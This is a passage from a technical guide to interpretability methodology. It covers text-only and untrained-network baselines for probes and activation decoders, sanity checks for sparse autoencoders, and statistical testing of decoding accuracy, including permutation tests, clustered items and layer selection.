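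Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used similar secrets in *Activation Oracles*. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In one test, the researchers used models that had learned a secret word through fine-tuning, and the prompts did not contain the word. The oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. A second test is less conclusive because the prompt contained the secret, encoded in base64, and a language model that read the prompt might be able to decode it. In a third test, the researchers gave the oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same prompt, so that its answers would reflect the fine-tuning more than the prompt.

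Even when the text doesn't reveal the answer, a decoder may still guess it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checked how often descriptions of one model's activations contained another model's secret word. This was rare except for generic words. For models based on Qwen2.5 7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models that had a different secret. A correct "book" is therefore much weaker evidence than a correct answer that the decoder rarely gives.

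Natural-language autoencoders especially need a text-only baseline. In these autoencoders, a verbalizer describes an activation in English and a reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both parts start their training on summaries of the text that came before the activation, so the verbalizer first learns to summarise the input.

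Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a text-only baseline for predicting a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of an essay's author. They gave Qwen3 8B either the document or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations on that document. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the documents alone. The result supports the claim that Qwen's activations hold information that Qwen doesn't report when asked, but it doesn't show that an auditor needs those activations, since the auditor could give the documents to Opus.

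In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours from conversations with language models and asked Opus 4.8 to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change each one. Opus saw either the transcript alone or the transcript plus output from one of three tools: an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder, or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into labelled features. None of the tools improved on the predictions Opus made from the transcript alone. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and after an overnight search for better prompts and settings.

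The tools changed some of Opus's predictions, making some worse and others better. Their outputs usually included both the behaviour and the part of the prompt to be edited, but seldom connected the two. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output had contained an explicit statement of the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The activations may hold little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt, so this result is weaker evidence about targets that the model computes while answering.

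*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) gives a general reason for such results. Reading activations can beat reading the transcript only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle, such as a word learned in fine-tuning. Denamganaï also compared true descriptions of activations with false ones, using the autoencoder's own reconstructor to score how well each fitted. The true description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat a version with one false claim only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. A decoder can therefore score perfectly against descriptions shuffled from other examples while its details remain unreliable.

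### When a text-only baseline is too strict

A text-only baseline can be impossible to beat even when the model clearly holds the value, as with the atomic numbers in the filler-token study. This makes it too strict a test of whether the model holds the value. It is appropriate for testing the stronger claims that the model's processing made the value easier to decode, or that the activations reveal something the text doesn't.

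Even for those claims, subtracting the text-only accuracy can mislead when the text and the activations contain information about different parts of the answer. Suppose a probe given only word identities tags 90 of 100 words correctly. A probe given only the activations tags 30 correctly, including the ten the first probe missed, because the activations hold little information about the other 90. Subtraction gives −60 points, even though the activations contain the information needed to tag the ten words that word identities couldn't.

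Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues devised for this problem, gives the baseline information to both probes:

accuracy from (baseline + activations) − accuracy from (baseline + zeros)

The zeros keep the two inputs the same length. In the example, the combined probe could tag all 100 words correctly, for a conditional gain of 10 points.

Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to revisit a question from Hewitt and Liang's work on ELMo, whose first recurrent layer seemed to hold more information about parts of speech than its second. After subtracting what a probe could extract from the word vectors, the two layers held 0.20 and 0.16 bits of usable information. With conditional probing, they held 0.22 and 0.20 bits, because much of the difference had come from the second layer losing information that was already in the word vectors. Information about parts of speech also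 seemed to fade in the upper layers of RoBERTa, a later transformer, but the part that its input embeddings lacked persisted much further up. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the embeddings did not change the pattern across RoBERTa's layers.

The emotion study subtracted the word-count baseline's accuracy from the layer 11 probe's 63.6%, so its 9-point gain may understate what layer 11 adds to word counts. A probe trained on both could reach 63.6% using the activations alone, and combining them with word counts might raise its accuracy further. In practice, the extra inputs could also cause it to overfit.

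Conditional probing answers only part of the objection, because adding activations can't improve a baseline that is already perfect. This is the case when the baseline includes the answers of a language model that has read the question about tungsten and carbon. To test whether the network's processing made the atomic numbers easier to decode, a researcher has to condition on something weaker, such as the input embeddings.

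## Running the same decoder on an untrained network

Even before training, a network's layers move some information between tokens, which can make a probe more accurate. A probe on the input embeddings can't measure this effect because the embeddings come before the first layer. To measure it, a researcher can build a network with the same architecture but random weights, run the same text through it, and train the same kind of probe on its activations. That probe's accuracy is the untrained-network baseline.

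### Why random weights still give high accuracy

Suppose the researcher in the invented experiment replaces her language model with a randomly initialised transformer and again reads the residual stream at the last token. "Kenya" now has a random vector, but the vector is the same in every sentence. At initialisation, attention usually spreads almost evenly over the earlier tokens, so in a 20-token sentence about a twentieth of what the first attention layer adds at the last token comes from the "Kenya" vector, multiplied by a random matrix. The matrix is also the same in every sentence, and different words rarely end up with similar vectors. With enough labelled sentences, a probe can learn to detect "Kenya" in the mixture and output "Africa".

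Random networks also preserve some word order. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a running state, partly by multiplying the old state by a fixed matrix. A word from five steps ago has gone through that matrix more times than a word from one step ago, so a probe can distinguish them. Reservoir computing uses this property by keeping a recurrent network's random weights fixed and training only a readout.

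In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) measured the effect on LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. They trained MLP probes to predict parts of speech and supertags, 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. They also scored a rule that gives each word its most common label in the training data.

| Task and share of labelled data | Word's commonest label | Untrained LSTM | Best trained LSTM |
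|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, 100% | 89.9% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Parts of speech, 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertags, 100% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

With all the labels, the probe on the untrained network was more accurate than the simple rule, so it must have used information about neighbouring words. With 1% of the labels, it was less accurate than the rule. Zhang and Bowman suggested that the probe memorises combinations of words and their labels, which takes many examples. They tested this by training probes to predict a nearby word from a single activation vector, and the untrained networks did better than every trained one. The trained networks were better at tagging even though they kept less information about which words were nearby, which is good evidence that they had learned something about grammar.

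*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) compared trained and untrained networks that turn a sentence into one vector, all using the same pretrained word vectors. A probe on an untrained LSTM could tell which of 1,000 words a sentence contained 88.8% of the time, compared with 56.0% after the LSTM had learned to translate English into German. Another task was to detect whether a word in the sentence had been replaced with an unsuitable one, where chance is 50%. Accuracy was 54.2% with the average of the word vectors and 73.3% with the untrained LSTM, and training on translation raised the LSTM's result only to 73.4%.

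The baseline depends on the architecture, so an untrained LSTM would be the wrong comparison for a convolutional network. On the same task, an untrained convolutional network scored 61.4%, and training it to translate into German raised this to 72.8%.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using analysis methods that were standard at the time, they found parts of the salmon's brain whose signal significantly predicted the emotional content. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

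*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from this study and uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. Its first example uses BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and averaged each sentence's activations at every layer. They then tested each of the main directions of variation at each layer for correlation with whether the review was positive, and marked every correlation with p < 0.05. In 1,000 such tests, about 50 would pass by chance. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and they call this the easy case because a correction would remove the false positives.

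Results are harder to judge when they are far above guessing but not far above a random network. To find out how common such results are, the researchers ran three probing experiments and repeated each on 100 random versions of the network.

The first used 1,000 film-review sentences and the pretrained BERT. Probes at every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but at no layer was their accuracy statistically distinguishable from that of probes on the random networks. BERT's training may still have added information about sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a probe with 768 inputs and about 900 training sentences is noisy, so a larger dataset might have revealed a difference.

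In the second experiment, probes predicted parts of speech in 500 sentences. Only probes on BERT's middle layers outperformed those on the random networks, and the effect sizes were much smaller than against a baseline that always guessed the most common tag.

The third repeated an experiment by Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), who had used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. It used Pythia 160M, a small language model, and kept the trained embeddings in the random versions. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, about 100 standard deviations above guessing (Z ≈ 100). After the random layers, R² fell to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random versions (Z ≈ 25).

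A Z of 25 can come from a modest gap in R², because Z measures the gap in units of the variation between random networks, which can be tiny. If the random networks' R² values had a standard deviation of 0.004, a gap of 0.1 would give a Z of 25. The result is good evidence that the trained layers differ from random ones, but a reader also needs the gap in R² to judge how much the trained layers add.

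### What to randomise

| What the researcher does | What survives | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Redraws all weights | Architecture, tokenizer and text | Whether training mattered at all |
| Redraws all layers but keeps the embeddings | Learned similarities between words | Whether training the layers mattered |
| Redraws one layer | Everything learned in the others | Whether training that layer mattered |
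| Permutes the weights within each matrix | The trained values, in the wrong places | Whether the arrangement of the weights mattered |
| Rotates the activations at random | All the information in them | Whether the result depends on individual neurons |
| Uses an early training checkpoint | Whatever the network had learned by then | When the value became easy to decode |

Keeping the trained embeddings in an otherwise random network can make a large difference. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) searched language models for a small set of weights that could, on its own, predict each token from the one before it. The search failed in fully random networks, but when Pythia 1B was random except for its trained input and output embeddings, it found a set whose predictions correlated at 0.986 with those of a real bigram model. The embeddings alone, without those weights, were not enough. Researchers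 who keep the trained embeddings therefore keep much of what the network learned, and should report that they kept them.

Whether the embeddings are also randomised affects how to explain a baseline above chance. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) detected features from individual dimensions of the activations in three recent language models. Average scores were 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 for randomly initialised versions, compared with 0.50 for chance. The paper attributes the above-chance scores of the random versions to similarities between input embeddings. If the embeddings were random too, such similarities can't fully explain those scores, because random vectors for "Kenya" and "Uganda" are no more alike than those for "Kenya" and "piano". Choosing the best of many dimensions could also have raised the scores.

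A comment on the LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* describes a test on a "reset" version of LLaMA 2 13B, made by permuting each parameter's weights along its last dimension. Permutation keeps the trained values, which avoids having to choose a distribution for new ones. In the embedding matrix, similar words still have similar vectors if every word's vector gets the same permutation, but a separate permutation for each word destroys those similarities.

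A random rotation is useless as a null baseline for an ordinary linear probe. If R is the rotation, x an activation and w the probe's weights, then

(Rw) · (Rx) = w · x

so a probe trained on rotated activations can reach exactly the same accuracy. The rotation is a useful test for methods that read neurons one at a time, since it mixes them all together.

A fully random network is too weak a baseline for a decoder that isn't trained. A probe can learn to undo the network's scrambling, but the logit lens applies a fixed matrix. On a random network, the judge in the filler-token study would probably have received lists of unrelated tokens and scored close to its guessing rate, so this baseline would have added little to the shuffled-token control.

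Early checkpoints show when a value became decodable. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) trained identical probes at successive checkpoints and found that two moral-judgement tasks became decodable 4,000 training steps apart. For one of the tasks, the probes also had to beat word counts by at least 10 percentage points. This requirement is useful because accuracy could rise during training because the network encodes vocabulary better.

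### What to keep the same

The two networks should receive the same tokens and use the same training and test examples. The split is especially important when the dataset is small. The LessWrong discussion tried to explain why some probes scored below 50% on true and false statements about cities. Suppose five true and five false statements mention India, and the training set contains all five true ones but only three false ones. A probe that learns to answer "true" for India will be wrong on the two false statements left for testing. This mostly lowers the scores of networks whose activations contain little else the probe can use, usually the random ones, so it can exaggerate the benefit of training.

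The probes also need the same size, number of labels and amount of training. In Zhang and Bowman's part-of-speech results, for example, the trained networks' advantage grew from 3 points with all the labels to 20 with 1% of them. If part of the network is trainable, it should be trainable in both versions. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), which tested whether models represent who did what to whom, trained the token embeddings and an output layer on labelled data and left the other layers fixed. Its baseline did the same with random layers. Such a baseline can be hard to beat. Zhong and Andreas (2024) found that transformers could learn surprising algorithms when only their embeddings were trained.

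The researcher should repeat the tuning search on each network instead of reusing the trained network's settings, because the best layer or regularisation strength may differ. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) compared seven pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B with the released base model, using one layer and one set of experimental conditions throughout. This makes the comparison simple, but the researchers had chosen some of those conditions because the released model answered most accurately under them. Earlier checkpoints might have done better under other conditions.

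The scale of the random weights matters because every layer adds its output to the residual stream. If the weights are very small, the layers add almost nothing and the probe's input is still close to the input embeddings. If they are very large, the layers' output can be much larger than the embeddings and make them hard to detect. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) draws the weights from a normal distribution and varies its standard deviation σ, for which 0.02 is the usual default in the models it studies. Another option is to match the mean and variance of each trained matrix. Researchers should also standardise the activations of both networks before training the probes, because a penalty on large probe weights has more effect when activations are small.

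One untrained network is seldom enough for a baseline. Zhang and Bowman's two untrained LSTMs differed by 0.1 points on supertags when the decoder was trained on all the labels, but by 1.1 points when it was trained on 1% of them.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Its encoder determines which entries, called latents, are active, and its decoder holds the directions. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a recognisable concept.

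In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on several versions of the Pythia models. A language model wrote a description of each latent from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other texts activated the latent. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the AUROC of these judgments was similar whether the weights were trained or random.

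Their control used the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with a new random vector at every occurrence, which brought the AUROC close to 0.5. The control removed consistent word identity, which the random networks had kept and which seems to explain much of their success. Latents from random networks were mostly active on one or a few tokens. A latent that is active only on "Kenya" is easy to describe, and a judge can predict its behaviour almost perfectly. In the trained models, latents from later layers covered a wider range of tokens, but the AUROC did not capture this difference.

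Other results are more favourable to SAEs. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that a similar score clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in their smallest models. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that individual words in language already correspond to concepts and most are rare, which suits an SAE even before the network processes them. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, doesn't have to be rare or tied to any one input token.

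In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but made part of the SAE random. They tested how well a probe could recognise concepts such as a text's sentiment, topic or language from a single latent, chosen from tens of thousands. The accuracies below are for Gemma 2 2B, at one setting of how many latents could be active.

| Version of the SAE | Accuracy |
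|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.70 |
| Decoder fixed at random values | 0.70 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.65 |
| Guessing | 0.50 |

The second row is weaker evidence against the SAE than it looks, because the probe reads the latents' activity, which the encoder determines, and the encoder was still trained when the decoder was fixed. The random encoder is the better baseline for this test. It reached 0.65 because the language model's activations already contained the concepts and, as Korznikov and colleagues note, some latents in such a large dictionary will match a concept by chance. The fully trained SAE's chance-corrected score is 0.40 if guessing sets the chance level, but only 0.14 if the random encoder does.

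Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not of SAEs in general. Training did improve reconstruction substantially. In one comparison, a fully trained SAE explained 85% of the variance in the activations, compared with 58% for an SAE with a random decoder and 60% for one with a random encoder. But better reconstruction doesn't show that the individual latents are meaningful, and the single-latent test only weakly supports that claim.

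### Information the network merely passes on

A probe can score well on a random network without making an error, because the activations may really contain information from the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about its own part-of-speech result. The layers that failed to beat the random networks still contain grammatical information, since much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers.

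A value can therefore be decodable even when the untrained-network baseline is high, but a high baseline is a problem for the claim that the network learned to represent the value, or that its processing made the value easier to decode. The evidence for those claims is how much more accurately the value can be decoded from the trained network than from the untrained one.

Two probes can also score the same after learning different things. In the invented experiment, both could score 80%, the random network's probe by memorising which continent goes with each country's name and the trained model's by finding a direction that all African countries share. The researcher can check for this by training the probes on 40 of the countries and testing them on the other ten. If the random network's embeddings are random too, its probe should do no better than guessing on the new countries, unless other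 words in the sentences give clues. A probe that found a shared direction in the trained model should still do well.

Beating a random network can also be misleading, because random layers may damage information that trained layers only preserve. In the place-name experiment, R² was 0.45 at the embeddings and 0.38 after the random layers. A trained model that copied its embeddings forward unchanged would beat the random version by 0.07 without computing anything about geography. The trained model's final layers must also score above 0.45 to support the claim that the layers made locations easier to decode.

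## Testing whether an accuracy exceeds its baseline

A decoder can beat its baseline by luck. On 100 balanced yes-or-no items, a decoder that guesses at random has a 46% chance of getting more than 50 right. The margin above baseline needed to make luck an unlikely explanation depends on the number of test items, how independent they are, and how many layers and positions the researcher tried.

### The cut-off depends on the number of items

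If a decoder has the same chance c of being right on each of n independent items, the probability that it gets at least x right is

P(X ≥ x) = Σ C(n, i) cⁱ (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = x to n

This is the one-sided p-value of x correct answers against the baseline c. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is at most 0.05. For c = 50%, this gives the following cut-offs.

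| Test items | Correct answers needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 75.0% |
| 40 | 26 | 65.0% |
| 100 | 59 | 59.0% |
| 200 | 113 | 56.5% |
| 500 | 269 | 53.8% |
| 1,000 | 527 | 52.7% |
| 10,000 | 5,083 | 50.8% |

For large n, the cut-off is close to c + 1.645√(c(1 − c)/n), so quadrupling the number of items halves the margin by which accuracy must exceed c.

Brain-decoding experiments often have few trials, and Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) showed in *Exceeding chance level by chance* that small samples can produce accuracies well above chance even when there is nothing to decode. They generated 100 datasets of noise, labelled the samples arbitrarily and trained three types of classifier on them. With fewer than 100 samples, some classifiers scored 70% on two classes. Repeating the cross-validation up to 20 times barely reduced the variation in accuracy, and testing on one sample at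 a time increased it. A result has to exceed their published cut-offs, not just match them, so the 58% cut-off for 100 items requires at least 59 correct answers.

Their table also assumes equally common classes. In the invented experiment on continents, a probe that always predicts "Europe" scores 60%, so on 500 test sentences the cut-off is 319 correct answers, or 63.8%. Using one in six as the chance level would put the cut-off at about 20%.

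### Exact intervals and zero hits

A confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies compatible with a result. The lower limit of the exact 95% binomial interval is the true accuracy at which the decoder would score at least this high 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the true accuracy at which it would score this low or lower 2.5% of the time. For 400 correct answers out of 500, the interval runs from 76.2% to 83.4%.

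For 59 correct answers out of 100, the two-sided 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 68.7%. This result passes the one-sided test, but the interval still includes 50% because it allows only 2.5% for error on each side. The one-sided lower limit, which allows the full 5% on one side, is 50.3%.

Shuffled-token controls often produce no hits, but this doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of no hits in n independent examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the rule of three, a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 3/n. After no hits in 300 examples, the true rate could still be 1%. The two-sided 95% interval has a slightly higher upper limit, about 3.7/n.

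In the filler-token study, the shuffled rate of 0.4% for element names on DeepSeek V3 is one hit in 236 examples. The exact confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.01% to 2.3%, so the true baseline could be several times the published figure but still far below the real accuracy of 86.4%.

### The permutation test

The binomial formula assumes that errors on different items are independent. Cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, breaks this assumption because the probes share most of their training data. The US National Institute of Mental Health warns in its course slides that cross-validated accuracies don't follow a binomial distribution. The binomial distribution has the correct average under guessing but the wrong spread. Combrisson and Jerbi found that binomial and permutation-test cut-offs were close on their simulated noise, but they cite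 work that found larger discrepancies with fewer than 100 samples.

A permutation test measures the spread by repeating the shuffled-label control many times:

1. Fix the whole procedure in advance, including how to choose the layer and the regularisation strength, and run it on the real labels.
2. Permute the labels among examples that would be interchangeable if the activations held nothing about the target, moving the labels of copies together and shuffling within groups if the baseline should keep their base rates.
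3. Run the whole procedure again on the permuted labels, with new probes and a new search for the best settings.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are m shuffled accuracies, and count the number b that are at least as high as the real one.
5. Calculate p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

If the researcher trained one probe on a separate training set, she can permute only the test labels and rescore the existing predictions. This is a valid test of whether this probe's predictions are related to the targets, and it takes almost no computing time. But it can't account for choices she made using the test data. With cross-validation, she has to retrain the probes after each permutation, because every label is used for both training and testing.

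The formula adds one because the real labels count as one of the arrangements. If the activations held no information about the target, the real accuracy would be equally likely to take any rank among the m + 1 accuracies, so it would be in the top b + 1 with probability (b + 1)/(m + 1). *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that using b/m instead produces too many false positives. With 20 shuffles and a 5% threshold, b/m counts a result as significant if at most one shuffle matches or beats the real accuracy, which happens by chance 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time.

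The error is more serious when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of a study that tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene has any effect, b/m will be exactly zero for about 30 of them, and no correction for multiple tests can raise a p-value of zero. Testing 30,000 latents of a sparse autoencoder in this way would cause the same problem.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that (b + 1)/(m + 1) is exact when the shuffles differ from one another and from the real arrangement. Independent random shuffles can repeat, so the formula slightly overstates the p-value. Phipson and Smyth calculate that it overstates a p-value of 0.05 by about 2% when only 1,000 other outcomes are possible.

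The number of shuffles limits how small p can be. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the rows of Pythia 160M's unembedding matrix to recognise 35 categories of word, such as nouns for animals. This matrix produces the final token scores and has one row per token. For each category, they shuffled the labels 20 times among tokens of similar frequency, length and type. The smallest possible p-value was therefore 1/21, or about 0.048, so a category could reach the 5% level only if its probe scored higher with the real labels than with every shuffle.

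If the rows had contained no information about any category, one or two of the 35 categories would still have scored above all 20 of their shuffles by chance. All 35 exceeded the 95th percentile of their shuffles by training step 1,000, so 20 shuffles were enough for the overall conclusion. Dividing the 5% significance level among the 35 categories to support a claim about each one would have required at least 699 shuffles per category. He et al. present the shuffles only as a check for confounds.

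The same formula works for an untrained-network baseline. The experimenter redraws the network's weights instead of permuting the labels, and again has to retrain the decoder each time. If the trained network scores higher than all of 100 random versions, p is 1/101.

### Comparing two results on the same examples

A shuffled-token control scores the same examples twice, once with their own token lists and once with donors' lists. Some targets are easier in both conditions, for example because the judge often guesses gold. Comparing the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples ignores this. McNemar's test instead uses the examples on which the two conditions disagree. Suppose a researcher tests 200 examples and gets these counts:

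| | Donor's list: right | Donor's list: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Own list: right** | 10 | 20 |
| **Own list: wrong** | 8 | 162 |

The judge scores 15% with the examples' own lists and 9% with the donors' lists. On 28 examples, it is correct with only one of the two lists. If the lists made no difference, that list would be equally likely to be the example's own or the donor's, like 28 coin tosses. The probability that it would be the example's own at least 20 times is 0.018. A test that treated the two sets of 200 answers as independent samples would give about 0.03.

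McNemar's test also suits comparisons with a text-only baseline. In the emotion study, the probe on layer 11 was right on about 509 of 800 descriptions and word counts on about 437. Those totals don't show how many descriptions only one of the two predictors got right, but there can be at most 654, with 363 in the probe's favour and 291 against. In that case the one-sided p-value would be about 0.003, and with less disagreement it would be smaller. If the descriptions are independent, luck in the choice of test items is therefore a poor explanation for the 9-point gain.

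The test is only approximate for shuffled tokens, because every list appears twice, once with its own target and once with another example's. A permutation test on the pairing avoids this problem. If the judge's prompt contains only the list, the researcher only has to rescore the saved answers. She should use ordinary permutations for this p-value, because derangements exclude every arrangement that shares a pair with the real one, and the argument that gave (b + 1)/(m + 1) then no longer holds exactly.

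### Items that are right or wrong together

Tokens from the same document share a topic and a style, and prompts about the same fact share an answer. A decoder that fails on one will often fail on the others, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated items. If every group has g items and the correlation between the results of two items in a group is ρ, n items are worth about

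n / (1 + (g − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose a researcher tests a balanced yes-or-no probe on 10,000 tokens, 200 from each of 50 documents, and ρ is only 0.05. The tokens are worth about 913 independent items, and the cut-off rises from 50.8% to about 52.7%.

In the continent experiment, the 500 test sentences covered 50 countries, with ten sentences each. If the probe gets either all ten of a country's sentences right or all ten wrong, its 400 correct answers amount to 40 correct countries out of 50. The exact interval then runs from 66.3% to 90.0%, more than three times as wide as the interval for 500 independent sentences.

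When the examples come in groups, such as ten sentences about each of 50 countries, the researcher has to resample whole groups. To calculate an interval, she draws 50 countries at random with replacement, includes all ten sentences each time a country is drawn, and recalculates the accuracy or the gain over the baseline. After several thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results is an approximate 95% confidence interval. In a paired test of real against shuffled tokens, she can randomly swap the two conditions, but she must swap all prompts about the same fact together.

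Training and test sets can share groups too. According to BCCN Munich's *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data*, a summary of research by Jamalabadi and colleagues, a classifier can use groupings within each class to score above chance even when the classes don't differ. The bias grows with the variation between groups. Permuting labels by group instead of by item kept the false positive rate at the intended level.

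He and colleagues found a small effect of this kind. Their vocabulary contained variants of the same word, such as "dog" and "Dog", and 37% of the test tokens that belonged to a category had a variant in the training set. When they kept variants on the same side of the split, the median accuracy at the end of training fell from 87.4% to 84.1%. One category, with 24 tokens from only 14 words, was at 50% throughout training under the new split, so its earlier success had come from the variants. The label shuffles could not have revealed this, because they broke the link between variants that the real labels preserved.

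A small number of groups also limits how low the p-value can be. Suppose a dataset has six documents, and every token in a document has the same label, "yes" for three documents and "no" for the other three. There are 20 ways to assign the labels. But swapping "yes" and "no" everywhere usually leaves a retrained probe's accuracy unchanged, so there are only ten different outcomes and p can't be lower than 0.1. Adding more tokens from the same six documents wouldn't lower this minimum.

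### Choosing among layers and positions

On 200 balanced items, 112 correct answers have a one-sided p-value of 0.052, just short of the usual threshold. Suppose a researcher tests a separate probe at each of 60 layers, and none of the activations contain anything about the target. If the layers' results are independent, the probability that at least one probe gets 112 or more right is

1 − (1 − 0.052)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.96

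On average, the best of the 60 probes would score about 58%. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% across all the layers, she would need a cut-off of 123 correct answers, or 61.5%. If she also tried ten token positions at each layer, she would have 600 results to choose from and need an even higher cut-off.

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, by Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, defines "double dipping" as using the same data to select a result and to test it. Noise influences the selection, so the selected result looks better than it would on new data.

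One remedy is to choose the layer on separate data, as the emotion study did. The ordinary cut-off then applies to the final test, but that test has fewer items. If the researcher uses 100 of her 200 items to choose the layer, she needs 59 correct answers on the other 100.

The other remedy uses all the data for the test. In each shuffle, she permutes the labels once, retrains the probes at every layer on those same labels and records the best layer's accuracy. She then compares the best layer's accuracy on the real labels with these shuffled accuracies, using the same formula for p. If she also chose among positions or types of probe, she has to repeat those choices in every shuffle. *Spatial frequency supports the emergence of categorical representations in visual cortex*, a brain-decoding study, corrected its p-values in this way, using the maximum accuracy across all its tests.

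In a transformer, neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so their probes tend to be correct by chance on the same examples. The false-alarm rate for 112 correct answers would stay at 5.2% if all 60 layers gave identical predictions, but would rise to about 41% if they behaved like ten independent layers. The best-layer shuffle accounts for these correlations because each shuffle gives all the layers the same labels.

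The simpler Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests. It works however the tests are correlated, but it is too strict when they largely repeat each other. *HD-EEG Based Classification of Motor-Imagery Related Activity* made 14 comparisons on 300 trials and raised its cut-off from 167 correct answers to 175.

Selection can also make a baseline too high. He et al. used probes to classify the subject of a sentence as singular or plural from the hidden states of Pythia 6.9B partway through its training. For comparison, they decoded the same states with unembedding matrices from other points in training and reported the best result. They call this result an upper bound because they chose the matrix after scoring. At step 512, the probe was close to perfect and the best matrix was at chance, a gap that choosing the best matrix could only have narrowed.

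### Accuracies below chance

A probe that has learned nothing can score well below chance under cross-validation. Suppose a dataset has 50 true and 50 false statements, and the researcher tests on one statement at a time and trains on the other 99. If she leaves out a true statement, the training set has 49 true statements and 50 false ones, so a probe that always predicts the most common training label predicts "false" and is wrong. If she leaves out a false statement, it predicts "true" and is wrong again, so its accuracy is 0%.

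Keeping the classes balanced in every training set prevents this, but a subtler version remains. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, traced it to the class means. Let d be the difference between the two classes' average activations along some direction. If a third of each class is in the test set, then

(2/3)d(training) + (1/3)d(test) = d(all)

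When the classes barely differ overall, d(all) is close to zero, so the training and test differences must have opposite signs. The probe learns that true statements lie to the right, but they lie to the left in the test set. In a blog post about the paper, Etzel (2016) simulated 12 examples of each of two almost identical classes. In one of the three splits, the probe classified only one of eight test examples correctly.

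The effect averages out over many datasets, but not over the splits of one dataset. When there is nothing to decode, some datasets still have a large enough d(all) for the probe to score above 50%. Jamalabadi and colleagues found that with few samples and weak effects, the most common accuracy was above chance, while a long tail of results lay far below it. A cross-validated accuracy of 55% on such data is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. They recommend reporting p-values from randomisation tests.

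Etzel agrees with that advice, although she questions the odd shapes of some of the paper's null distributions. When chance is 50%, she takes an accuracy below about 45% as a sign of a problem, usually too little data or a fault in the analysis. Such a result is not evidence that the brain region, or in our case the layer, represents the target in reverse.

Flipping below-chance predictions is a valid fix only if the training data show that they need flipping. *Predicting malaria outbreaks from sea surface temperature variability* reports forecasts that scored below chance on test data but well above it on training data. Nobody could have known to flip them before seeing the test outcomes, so the researchers treated them as having no skill.

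Shuffling the labels can help to find the cause of below-chance accuracy. If the shuffled accuracies also centre well below 50%, the data split is probably responsible, as in the example with 99 training statements. One of Etzel's readers, who was decoding which of two sounds a subject had heard, instead got about 30% accuracy with the real labels and 50% with shuffled ones. Etzel suspected mislabelled data or a processing error and suggested checking whether each part of the data contained equal numbers of both sounds. The video dataset described earlier, in which the two copies of a clip always had opposite labels, would produce the same pattern if a researcher shuffled its labels freely.

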